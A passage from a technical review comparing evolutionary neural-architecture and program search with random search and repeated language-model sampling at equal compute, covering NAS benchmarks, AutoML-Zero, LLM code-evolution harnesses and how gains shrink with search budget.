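Early stopping alone closed most of the gap on Penn Treebank and about half of it on CIFAR-10, where the stronger random search also used more compute than the old one. Weight sharing brought random search roughly level with DARTS, though the table slightly overstates its performance. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the Penn Treebank search with new random seeds, perplexity was 56.5, worse than DARTS. Six runs on CIFAR-10 gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, and the table shows the lowest. They could measure this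 variation, but of twelve papers that had introduced new architecture-search methods at leading conferences since 2018, none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

None of the methods they ran keeps a population, so the experiment doesn't test evolution directly. They only quote a result for AmoebaNet-B, a relative of AmoebaNet-A, which reached 2.55% error after a search of 3,150 GPU-days. It came from a different search space, so we can't tell how much of its lower error is due to selection. The search time is also doubtful, because Real and colleagues evolved AmoebaNet-B on Google's TPU chips, using larger networks and longer training, while 3,150 GPU-days is what one of their main runs took on K40 GPUs.

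Other comparisons have similar gaps. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that Sciuto and colleagues found better language-processing cells with random search than with any other method they tried. In *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (2024), random search often beat two descendants of DARTS on datasets they had not been tuned for, although one descendant scored highest on two of the eight. Neither descendant uses evolution. *Neural Architecture Search using Progressive Evolution* (2022) reports that an evolutionary method beat random search, but the random search took less time, so the budgets were unequal.

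To make such results comparable, Li and Talwalkar suggest reporting how many times as much compute random search would need to match a new method. If random search can match the method with the same compute, the method has no advantage over it, however accurate it is.

### How little some spaces leave to find

Random search may do well because it is a good method or because almost any architecture in the space performs well. To separate these explanations, researchers need a baseline that does no search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) calls this baseline random sampling, in which the program draws one architecture and returns it untested.

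Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times and drew eight random architectures from the same search space. They trained all sixteen architectures in the same way and compared the two averages. In 13 of the 40 cases, the searched architectures did worse on average than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the largest improvement from any method was 0.69 percentage points.

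Only one of the eight, NSGA-Net, is a conventional evolutionary algorithm. In relative terms, its networks were 0.48% less accurate than the random average on CIFAR-10 and between 0.43% and 2.00% more accurate on the other four datasets. These gains don't show that selection helped, because a random search that tests many networks and keeps the best should also beat the average. With a population of 40 and 30 generations of 20 offspring, NSGA-Net also tested only about 640 networks per run, roughly a thirtieth as many as each 2018 run.

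How researchers trained the networks mattered much more than how they searched for them. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them under ten protocols. The simplest ran for 600 passes over the training data with no special techniques. The most elaborate ran for 1,500 passes on wider networks and added techniques such as altering the training images and switching off random parts of the network during training. The two protocols differed by more than three percentage points in accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the best protocol, one of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time. Researchers who introduce a new search method and a better training protocol in the same paper can therefore easily credit the search with the protocol's gains.

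To find out how much the architectures differ, the researchers fully trained 214 random ones from the DARTS space under a single protocol. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If the scores follow a normal curve, the best of just ten random draws should reach about 97.4%, less than 0.2 points below the best of all 214. Part of that small spread is noise, since training the same architecture from two random seeds changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39. Across 32 architectures, the rankings from the two seeds agreed on the order of only about three pairs in four.

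Most of the accuracy of these networks comes from human design. Yang and colleagues trained 56 random architectures built from a deliberately poor set of operations, and accuracy fell by only 0.18 points compared with the usual set. The drop was probably small because people had already designed the layout of the cells, which no search could change, and that layout keeps the accuracy of even a badly chosen network close to the best.

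A sample of 214 provides little information about architectures rarer than one in a few hundred, which a run of 20,000 models is much more likely to find. The results are therefore compatible with those of 2018. Evolution can beat random search reliably over five repeats and still gain very little in a space where nearly every architecture is good.

### Where good candidates are rare

Suppose a share p of all candidates is good enough. Random search then needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of finding one. If one candidate in a hundred is good enough, that is about 300 draws, and a cleverer method can save only a small fraction of them. If one in ten million is good enough, random search needs about 30 million draws, and selection could save far more.

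*AutoML-Zero* compares evolution with random search in a space where working programs are rare. Each program is a whole learning algorithm with three parts: one sets up the memory, one makes predictions and one learns from the correct answers. The programs can use 65 basic operations, none more advanced than high-school mathematics, which exclude derivatives and ready-made machine-learning components. A mutation adds or removes an instruction, changes one of an instruction's inputs or outputs, or rewrites a whole part at random. Even for a trivial task, as few as 1 in 10^12 programs may work.

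To measure how selection performs as solutions become rarer, Real and colleagues first ran a very long random search on each of several simple tasks. They used the share of programs that beat a hand-designed algorithm as the density of good solutions. They then ran many small evolution experiments with the same total number of programs. Because a single run may produce many copies of one good program, they counted at most one success per experiment, which put evolution at a disadvantage.

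The first task was linear regression, predicting a number as a weighted sum of eight others. About one random program in 10^7 was good enough, and evolution succeeded five times as often per program tested as random search. Still, each evolution experiment tested 10,000 programs, so only about one experiment in 200 found a solution.

Evolution's lead over random search widened as solutions became rarer. The researchers compared four kinds of task, in which the search had to produce either a complete algorithm or only its learning part, for data with or without a constant offset. They give a number only for the fivefold ratio and show the larger ratios in a chart. To give random search a chance, they had limited the programs to the necessary operations and fixed their length in advance.

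When the researchers used data generated by a small neural network, random search found nothing, so no ratio can be calculated, but evolution still succeeded. Given 100 such tasks at once, it produced a program that contained a two-layer neural network and the standard method for training one, although here too the researchers allowed only the operations that such a program needs. In a later set of 20 experiments, they lifted most of these restrictions and started from empty programs. Thirteen of the resulting algorithms beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new tasks. The best distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network.

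Random search fails in this space because good programs are rare. Evolution can do better because a partly correct program makes smaller errors than a useless one, so selection can keep it and later mutations can improve it. Real and colleagues attribute evolution's advantage to such intermediate discoveries. If every program either solved the task or scored zero, no parent would be better than another, and evolution would be as undirected as random search. Selection should therefore help most when good candidates are rare and the score rewards partial progress towards them.

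Evolution's advantage may also grow with the size of the architecture space, though the evidence is weaker. In small experiments from 2018, Real and colleagues enlarged the NASNet space, first from 8 operations to 19 and then from 5 combinations per cell to 15. Evolution's early lead over reinforcement learning was most noticeable in the largest space. They did not run random search there, so the experiments don't show whether evolution's lead over random search also grew.

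### Cheaper tests for evolution

Evolution can also test candidate networks with less compute. *EcoNAS* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports an evolutionary search that took 8 GPU-days and found networks about as accurate as those from the 3,150-GPU-day search of 2018. The reduction came mainly from looking for a better proxy task.

They trained 50 random networks in full on CIFAR-10 and ranked them by accuracy. Then they trained the same networks under 200 reduced settings, which used narrower layers, smaller images, fewer training examples or fewer passes through the data. For each setting they calculated how well the reduced ranking matched the full one, using Spearman's coefficient:

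ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks and K is the number of networks, here 50. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, and a value near 0 means that the reduced setting says almost nothing about the full one.

Narrowing the networks generally kept the order well, while shrinking the images tended to disturb it. For the same number of training steps, using all the examples worked better than using half of them for twice as many passes. The proxy from the 2018 evolution experiments kept the order less well than the best alternatives, some of which took far less compute.

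For the search, Zhou and colleagues used networks with 8 channels in the first cell instead of 36, and images of 8 × 8 pixels instead of 32 × 32. They kept all the training examples and made 60 passes over them. By their rule of thumb, and for networks of equal depth, this takes roughly a fiftieth of the arithmetic that the 2018 proxy needed for each candidate. The full saving is nearly 400-fold, which leaves a factor of about eight to explain. Some of it comes from testing in stages, which uses a fast proxy to discard weak candidates and gives only the promising ones longer training. Faster chips or fewer candidates may account for the rest.

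EcoNAS mutates the most accurate networks it has found, as aging evolution does, but needs less compute to reach each point on the best-so-far curve. Other methods can benefit in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that a better proxy also reduced the compute DARTS needed for its search, and early stopping had already done something similar for random search. We therefore can't fairly compare EcoNAS's 8 GPU-days with a random search that trains every candidate at full length, or the random searches of 2019 with an evolutionary search that does so.

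## Language-model evolution against repeated sampling at equal cost

When a language model writes the candidates, the baseline for evolutionary search is repeated sampling at equal cost. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2026, using problems from mathematics, scheduling and the design of AI agents. The candidates were programs that train models in only one set of problems, taken from data-science contests, so the results may not carry over to searches for neural architectures or training recipes.

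### What the evolutionary systems add

An evolutionary system must choose which earlier programs to put in each prompt, and researchers call the software that makes these choices a harness. OpenEvolve, Asankhaya Sharma's open-source version of AlphaEvolve, is a widely used harness. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt OpenEvolve piece by piece, starting from a much simpler loop that prompts the model for several changes to the best program so far, scores them and repeats. OpenEvolve differs from that loop in four ways.

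1. It draws parents from an archive of the highest-scoring programs instead of always using the best one.
2. Now and then it draws a parent from all the programs tried so far, including poor ones.
3. It makes fewer changes per round and runs more rounds.
4. It adds other programs to the prompt as inspiration, chosen for variety, and divides the population into islands that sometimes exchange material.

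ShinkaEvolve is designed to get good results from fewer proposals. It chooses parents more carefully, rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones, and sends more calls to whichever language models have been doing well.

OpenEvolve's rules stay fixed during a run, and users often have to tune them for each problem. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its rules to recent progress. Apart from a small constant, each island explores with probability

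I = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G),

where G is a running average of the squared relative improvements in the island's best score. When an island explores, it picks a parent at random and asks the model for a different approach. Otherwise it favours high-scoring parents and asks for refinements. A stalled island has a G near zero and explores about 70% of the time. By this formula the adjustment is slight, because an island that improved by 10% at every step would still explore about 65% of the time. AdaEvolve also gives more of the budget to islands that have made progress recently. When every island stalls, it starts a new one and asks a separate language model to suggest a different kind of algorithm.

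Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, let a language model rewrite the selection rules. EvoX starts by choosing earlier programs at random. After each batch of proposals, it checks how much the best score has risen. If the rise is too small, the model writes a new rule, using a record of how well earlier rules worked and what the population looked like at the time. The search then continues with the same population.

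The AdaEvolve paper reports that the system beat the open-source alternatives across 185 problems. Liu and colleagues report that EvoX did so on 96% of their mathematical and systems benchmarks, with 100 iterations for each system. Both comparisons are between evolutionary systems, so they don't show what repeated sampling would achieve at the same cost.

### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

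*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods, repeated sampling and sequential conditioned sampling, on nine problems that AlphaEvolve had already worked on. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Google's Gemini 2.5 models. In sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes 20 programs per round for ten rounds, then starts afresh. After the first round, the prompt includes three programs from the previous round and their scores. These programs are chosen at random from those that ran without errors, so the model can learn from earlier attempts even though the method never selects by score.

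All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat repeated sampling five to two and lost to sequential conditioned sampling four to three. These counts are too close to establish which method is best, especially as the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense. ShinkaEvolve's added complexity brought no clear advantage at this budget, even though the researchers tuned some of its settings and Robert Lange, its lead author, helped with the runs.

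A larger budget might change the result. One problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while no method reached more than 438 for $20. AlphaEvolve's result probably cost much more and involved more expert help. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple method competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

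The simple methods also did well on other tasks. With 50 programs per problem, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark. When the task was to design an agent that answers competition mathematics questions, repeated sampling and ShinkaEvolve were indistinguishable once the researchers repeated the noisy evaluations.

The data-science contests were the tasks most similar to model training. Each method had 24 hours and one GPU to produce a program that makes predictions from a dataset. Repeated sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such contests, in only two of the ten contests, while sequential conditioned sampling beat it in six. First attempts almost never ran without errors, so the researchers had to add debugging to both simple methods. Showing the model its earlier attempts appears to have helped here, although selecting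 them by score was again unnecessary.

Differences between prompts can easily be mistaken for differences between methods. In one of the nine problems, the goal is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this problem contains expert hints, and with them all three runs found the packing that its developers had reported. With a prompt that did little more than state the task, one of three runs found it. The same hints slightly worsened the results of both simple methods, perhaps because the hints addressed mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

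### Changing the problem instead of the search

When several methods stop at the same score, they may have reached the limit of the search space. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the uncertainty inequality, a problem in Fourier analysis where the goal is to lower a bound. Mathematicians had obtained a bound of 0.3523 by building a function from four standard polynomials and adjusting their weights. AlphaEvolve kept that formulation and reached 0.3521, as did all three methods in the $20 comparison.

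The researchers then allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them so that a computer could handle the larger ones reliably. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached a bound of 0.3482. Search alone had lowered the bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much. Narrowing the search space made the results worse. When each circle's radius in the packing problem was capped at 0.1, all three methods reached a total radius of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 in good solutions without the cap.

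A single widened problem is weak evidence for a general rule, and the choice of method did matter on problems where the searches hadn't reached the limit. On the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, ShinkaEvolve reached 0.8955 and repeated sampling reached 0.8739. But people found the better formulation of the uncertainty inequality, and improving only the search algorithm would have missed nearly all of the available gain.

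### Counting tokens instead of proposals

A budget in dollars includes the cost of each method's prompts, but most researchers compare methods after equal numbers of proposals. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They analysed 600 logged runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, all using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each system had 40 runs of 200 iterations on each of five tasks. For comparison, the researchers drew 8,000 independent samples per task from the same model.

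Two of the tasks were mathematical problems, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three came from computer systems: scheduling requests to language models (PRISM), sending data to many destinations at low cost (Cloudcast) and scheduling transactions.

An evolutionary proposal took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and task, while an independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. The evolutionary prompt contains the program to be edited and others from the archive, and both grow during the run. On average, evolution uses about six times as many tokens as independent sampling when both produce the same number of candidates.

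At equal token budgets, evolution beat repeated sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of system and task. On one pair, repeated sampling was slightly ahead, though within the margin of error. On the other three, all from the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23 to 28%. Oved and colleagues also repeated parts of the comparison with other language models, as the table shows. Its second and last columns are for GPT-5 mini.

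| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | Evolution's margin with GPT-5 mini | Margin with another model | Sampling's gain from its last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.37% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.00% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | −1 to 5% | 53 to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 3.63% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 2 to 4% | 15 to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.44% |
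| PRISM | 4.8 | about 0% | 6 to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.38% |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution's average margin over repeated sampling was 9% at equal proposals and 7% at equal tokens. Matching tokens gave sampling six times as many attempts, but these added little because it had nearly stopped improving on most tasks. Checking the programs changed one result much more. AdaEvolve had appeared to beat sampling fivefold at transaction scheduling, but its margin fell to 2% once the researchers excluded programs that skipped most of the transactions.

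Oved and colleagues compare the two methods only until the supply of samples runs out, at 28 to 48 million tokens per task, which covers about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. They argue in evolution's favour that the margins are lower bounds, because evolution was still improving at that point while sampling had almost levelled off. This argument is least convincing for Cloudcast, where sampling still gained 3.63% from its last doubling. The analysis also favours evolution by using, at each budget, the number of parallel runs that turned out best, which nobody would know in advance. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, found that even the ranking of the three systems changes with how the budget is divided.

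A margin of a few per cent can also matter a lot when good solutions score close together. In circle packing, the best human result was 2.634, and the best results since are about 2.636. If evolution reached 2.63 with a 4% margin over sampling, then sampling reached only about 2.53, well short of the best human result.

Token counts also leave out the cost of running each candidate. If training a candidate cost as much as generating a million tokens, a proposal of 27,000 tokens and a sample of 5,000 would differ by only about 2% in total cost, and comparing the methods by number of candidates would be nearly fair. The sixfold correction applies when calls to the language model are the main expense.

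### Keeping only the best program

Even where editing earlier programs helps, most of the harness may be unnecessary. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a method that keeps only the best program so far. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edited versions of that program, and the best version replaces it if it scores at least as well. The method has no archive, no islands and no mechanism for keeping the candidates varied.

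The researchers ran Hill Sampling on three mathematical problems, using open-weight models of 20 to 32 billion parameters and eight GPUs. On circle packing, it set what they describe as a record among published methods after 14 rounds of 512 edits, which took under five hours. The new total radius, 2.635983085, exceeds the previous 2.635983077 by only about three parts in a billion, so the result is better read as a tie with the best systems, which is interesting mainly because the method is so simple.

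On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, where lower is better, Hill Sampling reached 0.380898, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. TTT-Discover, which trains its language model during the search, had reached 0.380876 with a much larger model.

The third problem asks for a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums. Hill Sampling reached 1.1095 and repeated sampling did equally well, but AlphaEvolve reached 1.1584. Beck and colleagues suspect that the starting program misled the model, because the program searched only among numbers below 250, while the best-known sets contain numbers that may run into the millions. They tried again with a different model, no starting program and a hint about the size of the numbers, and reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score. As with the uncertainty inequality, information about where to search helped more than a better search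 method.

Hill Sampling beat repeated sampling on circle packing, and its best run on the Erdős problem beat every repeated-sampling run. However, each method had only three runs, and the researchers matched the number of completions rather than tokens. Matching by completions probably favours Hill Sampling less than it favoured the systems that Oved and colleagues studied, because the repeated-sampling prompts here also contained a program, the original one.

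Beck and colleagues criticise the earlier studies for using simple methods that were too weak. They point out that the baselines of Gideoni and colleagues did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on any kind of task, and that the harnesses tested by Gupta and colleagues never matched AlphaEvolve's scores. This is a fair objection if the goal is to show that a simple method can reach the best known results, but a study doesn't need record scores to show whether complexity helps at a given budget. On the problem of sums and differences, Gideoni and colleagues reached 1.1237 with repeated sampling, which beats Hill Sampling's main result, though they used a different model.

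On the Erdős problem, the researchers also tried adding an archive of top programs, deliberately varied parents, separate subpopulations and feedback from running the code to Hill Sampling. Each addition lowered the score. This was one problem with one model, so the same features could still help elsewhere.

### Training the model raised the average but not the best

A search could also try to improve the language model that writes the programs. Beck and colleagues tried this with evolution strategies. In each round, they made 64 slightly different copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights, scored the programs that the copies wrote, and moved the original weights towards those of the copies that did well.

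On circle packing, training raised the average score of the programs. But the best score was higher with the learning rate set to zero, where the copies still varied at random while the original weights stayed fixed. Repeated sampling from the unaltered model did better than both, and Hill Sampling did best.

Training can raise the average score but lower the best one if it makes scores less varied. Suppose scores follow a normal curve, and training raises the average by half a standard deviation but halves the spread. The expected best score among 1,000 programs would fall from 3.24 to 2.12 original standard deviations above the original average.

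Some trained models produced less varied programs. Sampling from them more randomly restored the variety but didn't significantly improve the best score, so loss of variety can't be the whole explanation. Judging each copy by the best of eight programs instead of by one didn't solve the problem either. The finding applies to one training method on a few problems, and TTT-Discover's better result on the Erdős problem shows that a system that trains its model can still do well.

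### Whether one harness wins everywhere

Gupta and colleagues tested 30 harnesses on circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and the second autocorrelation inequality. They used four models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, giving 12 model-problem pairs. The tests took more than 3.1 million model calls. Their baseline always edits the best program so far, so it is almost the same as Hill Sampling. They ran each harness five times per pair and compared its best result with the best of five baseline runs, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 30 or 100.

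The highest-ranked harness differed from the baseline only in that, one time in five, it chose its parent at random from all earlier programs. It won on at least seven of the 12 pairs in 91% of the comparisons, which would normally count as statistically significant (p = 0.023). But if researchers test 30 harnesses that are no better than the baseline, one or two should pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. After a correction for this, p rose to 0.678. The full OpenEvolve design ranked last and won a majority of pairs in 3% of comparisons.

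No harness was therefore reliably better than the simple loop, though five runs per pair could easily miss a modest advantage. The study compared ways of improving programs but did not include repeated sampling, so it doesn't show whether improving a program works better than starting afresh. It also counted model calls without adjusting for prompt length, which probably favored OpenEvolve because its prompts contain extra programs.

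The researchers did better by starting several harnesses and dropping the weakest runs partway through. On the budget of five full runs, they could start 12, keep five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. This worked because scores at the halfway point predicted final scores well. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from the Heilbronn problem, and scores on the other two barely changed.

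### When repeated improvement pays

The Heilbronn problem also stood out in the $20 comparison, where repeated sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and sequential conditioned sampling 0.0365, which equals AlphaEvolve's result. Oved and colleagues attribute evolution's advantage on this problem to the long series of improvements that can be made by editing a good program. On their other tasks, with GPT-5 mini, a fresh sample was almost as good as an edited program and cost much less.

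One edit costs about as much as six samples, so a rough test of whether an edit is worthwhile is whether it is more likely than six new samples to improve on the best program. After n independent samples, the chance that the next one will be the best so far is about 1/n, as long as ties are rare. After 6,000 samples, six more have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a new best, so an edit needs a better chance than that. The calculation ignores the size of the improvement, but it shows why editing can overtake sampling late in a search even if most edits fail.

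Repeatedly improving a program is worthwhile when small changes to a good program often lead to a better one that the model would rarely write from scratch. The results for random mutations in *AutoML-Zero* fit the same pattern. In some tasks, small changes don't lead to the better program. Liu and colleagues describe a problem of placing models on GPUs in which refining a simple rule soon stopped helping, and further progress required treating the task as a different kind of problem. The model might reach that idea as easily in a fresh sample as by editing an earlier program.

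How much editing helps also depends on the language model. On Cloudcast, evolution had almost no advantage over repeated sampling with GPT-5 mini but beat it by more than half with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On circle packing, repeated sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 for $20, so later edits could improve the result very little. A stronger model may therefore reduce evolution's advantage on an easy task but make progress possible on a harder one where evolution previously had no useful program to edit.

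## How gains shrink as the search budget grows

Comparing methods at one budget shows which is better at that budget, but not how much a larger budget would add. To measure that, researchers must run the same search several times at each of several budgets and keep everything else the same. Few do this because they would have to repeat the largest search several times. The most careful measurements come from tiny learning programs and geometry puzzles, where scoring a candidate takes little compute. There is less evidence from searches that train full neural networks.

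### Two numbers from 2017

In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) evolved a population of 1,000 networks that each started with a single layer and classified images very badly. Each of 250 machines repeatedly picked two networks at random, removed the less accurate one, copied the other, then mutated and trained the copy. The copy, or child, kept its parent's weights wherever they still fitted, so training accumulated over the generations and the search ended with fully trained networks.

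The paper reports a mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 94.1% at 9 × 10^19 floating-point operations, and 94.6% for the best network at 4 × 10^20. Both numbers come from the same five runs. The smaller budget is the average compute used by one run, and the larger is the total for all five. No run was given a larger budget, so the half-point difference doesn't show the effect of giving a search four times the compute. If final accuracies follow a normal distribution with the reported standard deviation of 0.4 points, the expected best of five is about 94.6%, and ordinary variation between runs accounts for the whole difference.

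The random-search control is also hard to place on a curve of accuracy against compute, because it matched a normal run in machine-hours but not in operations. Real and colleagues switched off selection, so that the machines copied and removed networks at random, and accuracy reached only 87.3% in the same time on the same hardware. The control used 2 × 10^17 operations, about 1/450 as many as a normal run, because it produced mostly small networks and the machines spent much of their time on setup.

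Two further tests come closer to a controlled curve. In the first, accuracy rose with population size, based on five runs of equal length at each size. However, the researchers set the number of machines at a quarter of the population size, so larger populations presumably used more compute. In the second, accuracy rose when each network trained for longer, even though this left time for fewer networks. The paper shows both results only as plots, so we know that accuracy rose but not at what rate.

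The populations improved and then plateaued at levels that varied between runs, so some had stopped below what the method could reach. Real and colleagues suspected that these populations were stuck on a network that any single mutation made worse, although several mutations together might have improved it. When they temporarily raised the number of mutations per child from one to five, eight of ten populations escaped. Resetting every network's weights three times also tended to help, because it removed the advantage of poor designs that had only trained for longer. A flat best-so-far curve may therefore mean that a run is stuck even though the search space contains better networks.

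van Knippenberg, Menkovski and Consoli (2019), in *Evolutionary Construction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the search on a much smaller scale. Their text describes five machines with one GPU each, while their table of results lists ten machines and one.

| Machines | Accuracy after 12 hours | Accuracy after 24 hours | Networks trained in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7% | 59.7% | 299 |
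| 10 | 72.3% | 75.7% | 1,197 |

Doubling the search time added 3.4 points with ten machines and 1.0 with one machine. The original search, with 250 machines, reached about 86.9% after 24 hours, a figure that van Knippenberg and colleagues read off a plot. They report that their small search was ahead of the original after 12 hours, perhaps because its shorter list of mutations narrowed the search space. The table has only one result per setting, so we can't draw a more exact conclusion from it.

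### Tenfold steps in AutoML-Zero

The supplement to *AutoML-Zero* contains a better-controlled test. Real and colleagues ran the same search with 1, 10 and 100 parallel processes, repeating each setting 100 times. Every process stopped after 100 billion training steps, which took roughly 12 hours, so compute grew tenfold from one setting to the next. The evolved programs had to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images, with each image reduced to 16 numbers, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

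| Processes | Accuracy, basic search | Accuracy, full search | Full searches that beat logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.1% | 68.4% | 3% |
| 10 | 68.1% | 69.3% | 23% |
| 100 | 69.1% | 70.7% | 59% |

The full search saves compute by reusing the scores of programs that behave identically and by dropping weak programs early. It also tests some programs on handwritten digits for variety. Logistic regression, a standard simple method, scores 70.2% on these tasks.

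For the basic search, each tenfold increase in compute added one percentage point. For the full search, the first tenfold increase added 0.9 points and the second added 1.4. The averages are uncertain by 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the rise may be noise, but the gain per doubling shows no sign of shrinking over this hundredfold range. Even so, each further point takes about ten times as much extra compute as the last.

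In a related set of experiments, Real and colleagues used up to 1,000 processes. The full search scored 70.5% with 10 processes, 71.4% with 100 and 73.8% with 1,000. A stripped-down version, whose processes also didn't exchange programs, scored 70.0%, 70.0% and 70.3%. The full search with 10 processes therefore did about as well as the stripped-down one with 1,000. Its lead grew from 0.5 points with 10 processes to 3.5 with 1,000, so a comparison at the smallest scale alone would have missed most of its advantage. Perhaps these tasks need several discoveries in a row, and a small search ends before it has made the first.

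Several small searches would have been a better use of the compute than one large search. Ten separate searches with 10 processes each use as much compute as one with 100. Since 23% of the smaller searches beat logistic regression, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is 1 − 0.77^10, or about 93%. A single search with 100 processes beat it only 59% of the time. The processes in one search regularly swap programs, which may lead them all towards similar programs.

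### A formula for the remaining gap

Xing and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of how the results of language-model evolution change with the search budget. They used a simple loop in which the model edits the best program so far in each round, and varied the number of rounds T (depth) and the number of candidates per round N (width). Budgets ranged from 8 to 512 model calls, with ten runs for each split between depth and width. They tested five open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and four sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion. The two smallest models were tested only up to 128 calls.

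The three tasks were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem with 11 points, and a spacing problem, which asks for 16 points in the plane whose smallest distance is as large as possible relative to their largest. The researchers scaled every score so that V = 1 matches a leading published result. They then fitted the average scores with

log(1 − V) = β0 + a log T + b log N + c log T log N,

where the logarithms are natural and 1 − V is the gap that remains. The coefficients a and b describe how fast the gap shrinks with depth and with width. A negative c means that depth and width reinforce each other.

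For circle packing with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the coefficients are β0 = −0.020, a = −0.602, b = −0.496 and c = −0.027. With 8 rounds of 8 candidates, log T and log N are both 2.079, so the log of the remaining gap is −0.020 − 1.252 − 1.031 − 0.117 = −2.42. The gap itself is e^−2.42, or about 0.089.

| Rounds × candidates | Model calls | Remaining gap | Score | Added by the doubling |
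|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.089 | 0.911 | – |
| 16 × 8 | 128 | 0.056 | 0.944 | 0.033 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.038 | 0.962 | 0.018 |

Both doublings remove a similar share of the remaining gap, 37% and 33%, but the gain in score falls by almost half from the first to the second. Progress therefore looks steady when measured by the share of the gap removed, even though the returns in score are diminishing. Halving the gap takes about 3.2 times as many calls with a single chain of edits and about four times as many with repeated sampling.

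For circle packing, c is too close to zero to matter (p = 0.49), so depth and width work almost independently. On the spacing problem, the same model has a c of −0.106, which is very unlikely to be chance. The formula predicts that the best use of 512 calls on that problem is about 15 rounds of 33 candidates. A balance also did best in the measured averages, where the best split in the experiment reached 0.960, compared with 0.944 for repeated sampling and 0.820 for a single chain of 512 edits. A researcher who tested only single chains would badly underestimate what 512 calls can achieve.

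### What a known ceiling does to the curve

The formula needs a value for the ceiling, and gains have to shrink as scores approach it, however good the search is. At a score of 0.962, even unlimited compute could add only 0.038. The fall in gains from 0.033 to 0.018 is therefore partly due to having less room to improve, and doesn't show that the search has become less effective.

The choice of ceiling also affects how steady the progress looks. If the best possible score were 1.02 instead of 1, the two doublings in the table would remove 30% and then 24% of the gap, and the search would appear to be slowing on that scale too. This problem arises even in circle packing, where the scaled score uses a published result that later searches have narrowly beaten. One method that Xing and colleagues tested averaged 1.0003, which makes 1 − V negative, so its logarithm is undefined.

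They fitted the formula only to settings that scored below 0.97 and describe it as a summary of their data, not a law that predicts new results. It can be far off outside that range. For 512 parallel calls on circle packing, the formula gives a gap of 0.044, but the measured average score was 0.989, a gap of only 0.011.

The ceiling is harder to choose for neural networks. Some pictures have wrong or ambiguous labels, and a network of limited size can't learn everything, so the best possible accuracy is below 100% by an unknown amount. Anyone using a formula of this kind would have to guess that amount, and whether the returns appeared to diminish would depend partly on the guess.

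### The cost of a larger language model

Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same number of calls, but most of the advantage disappeared when Xing and colleagues compared them by floating-point operations instead of calls. The curves for the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters nearly coincide on the spacing problem, and the curves for the 8 and 14 billion parameter models nearly coincide on circle packing, at least below the ceiling. Within this group, using a larger model and making more calls to a smaller one are roughly interchangeable ways to use compute.

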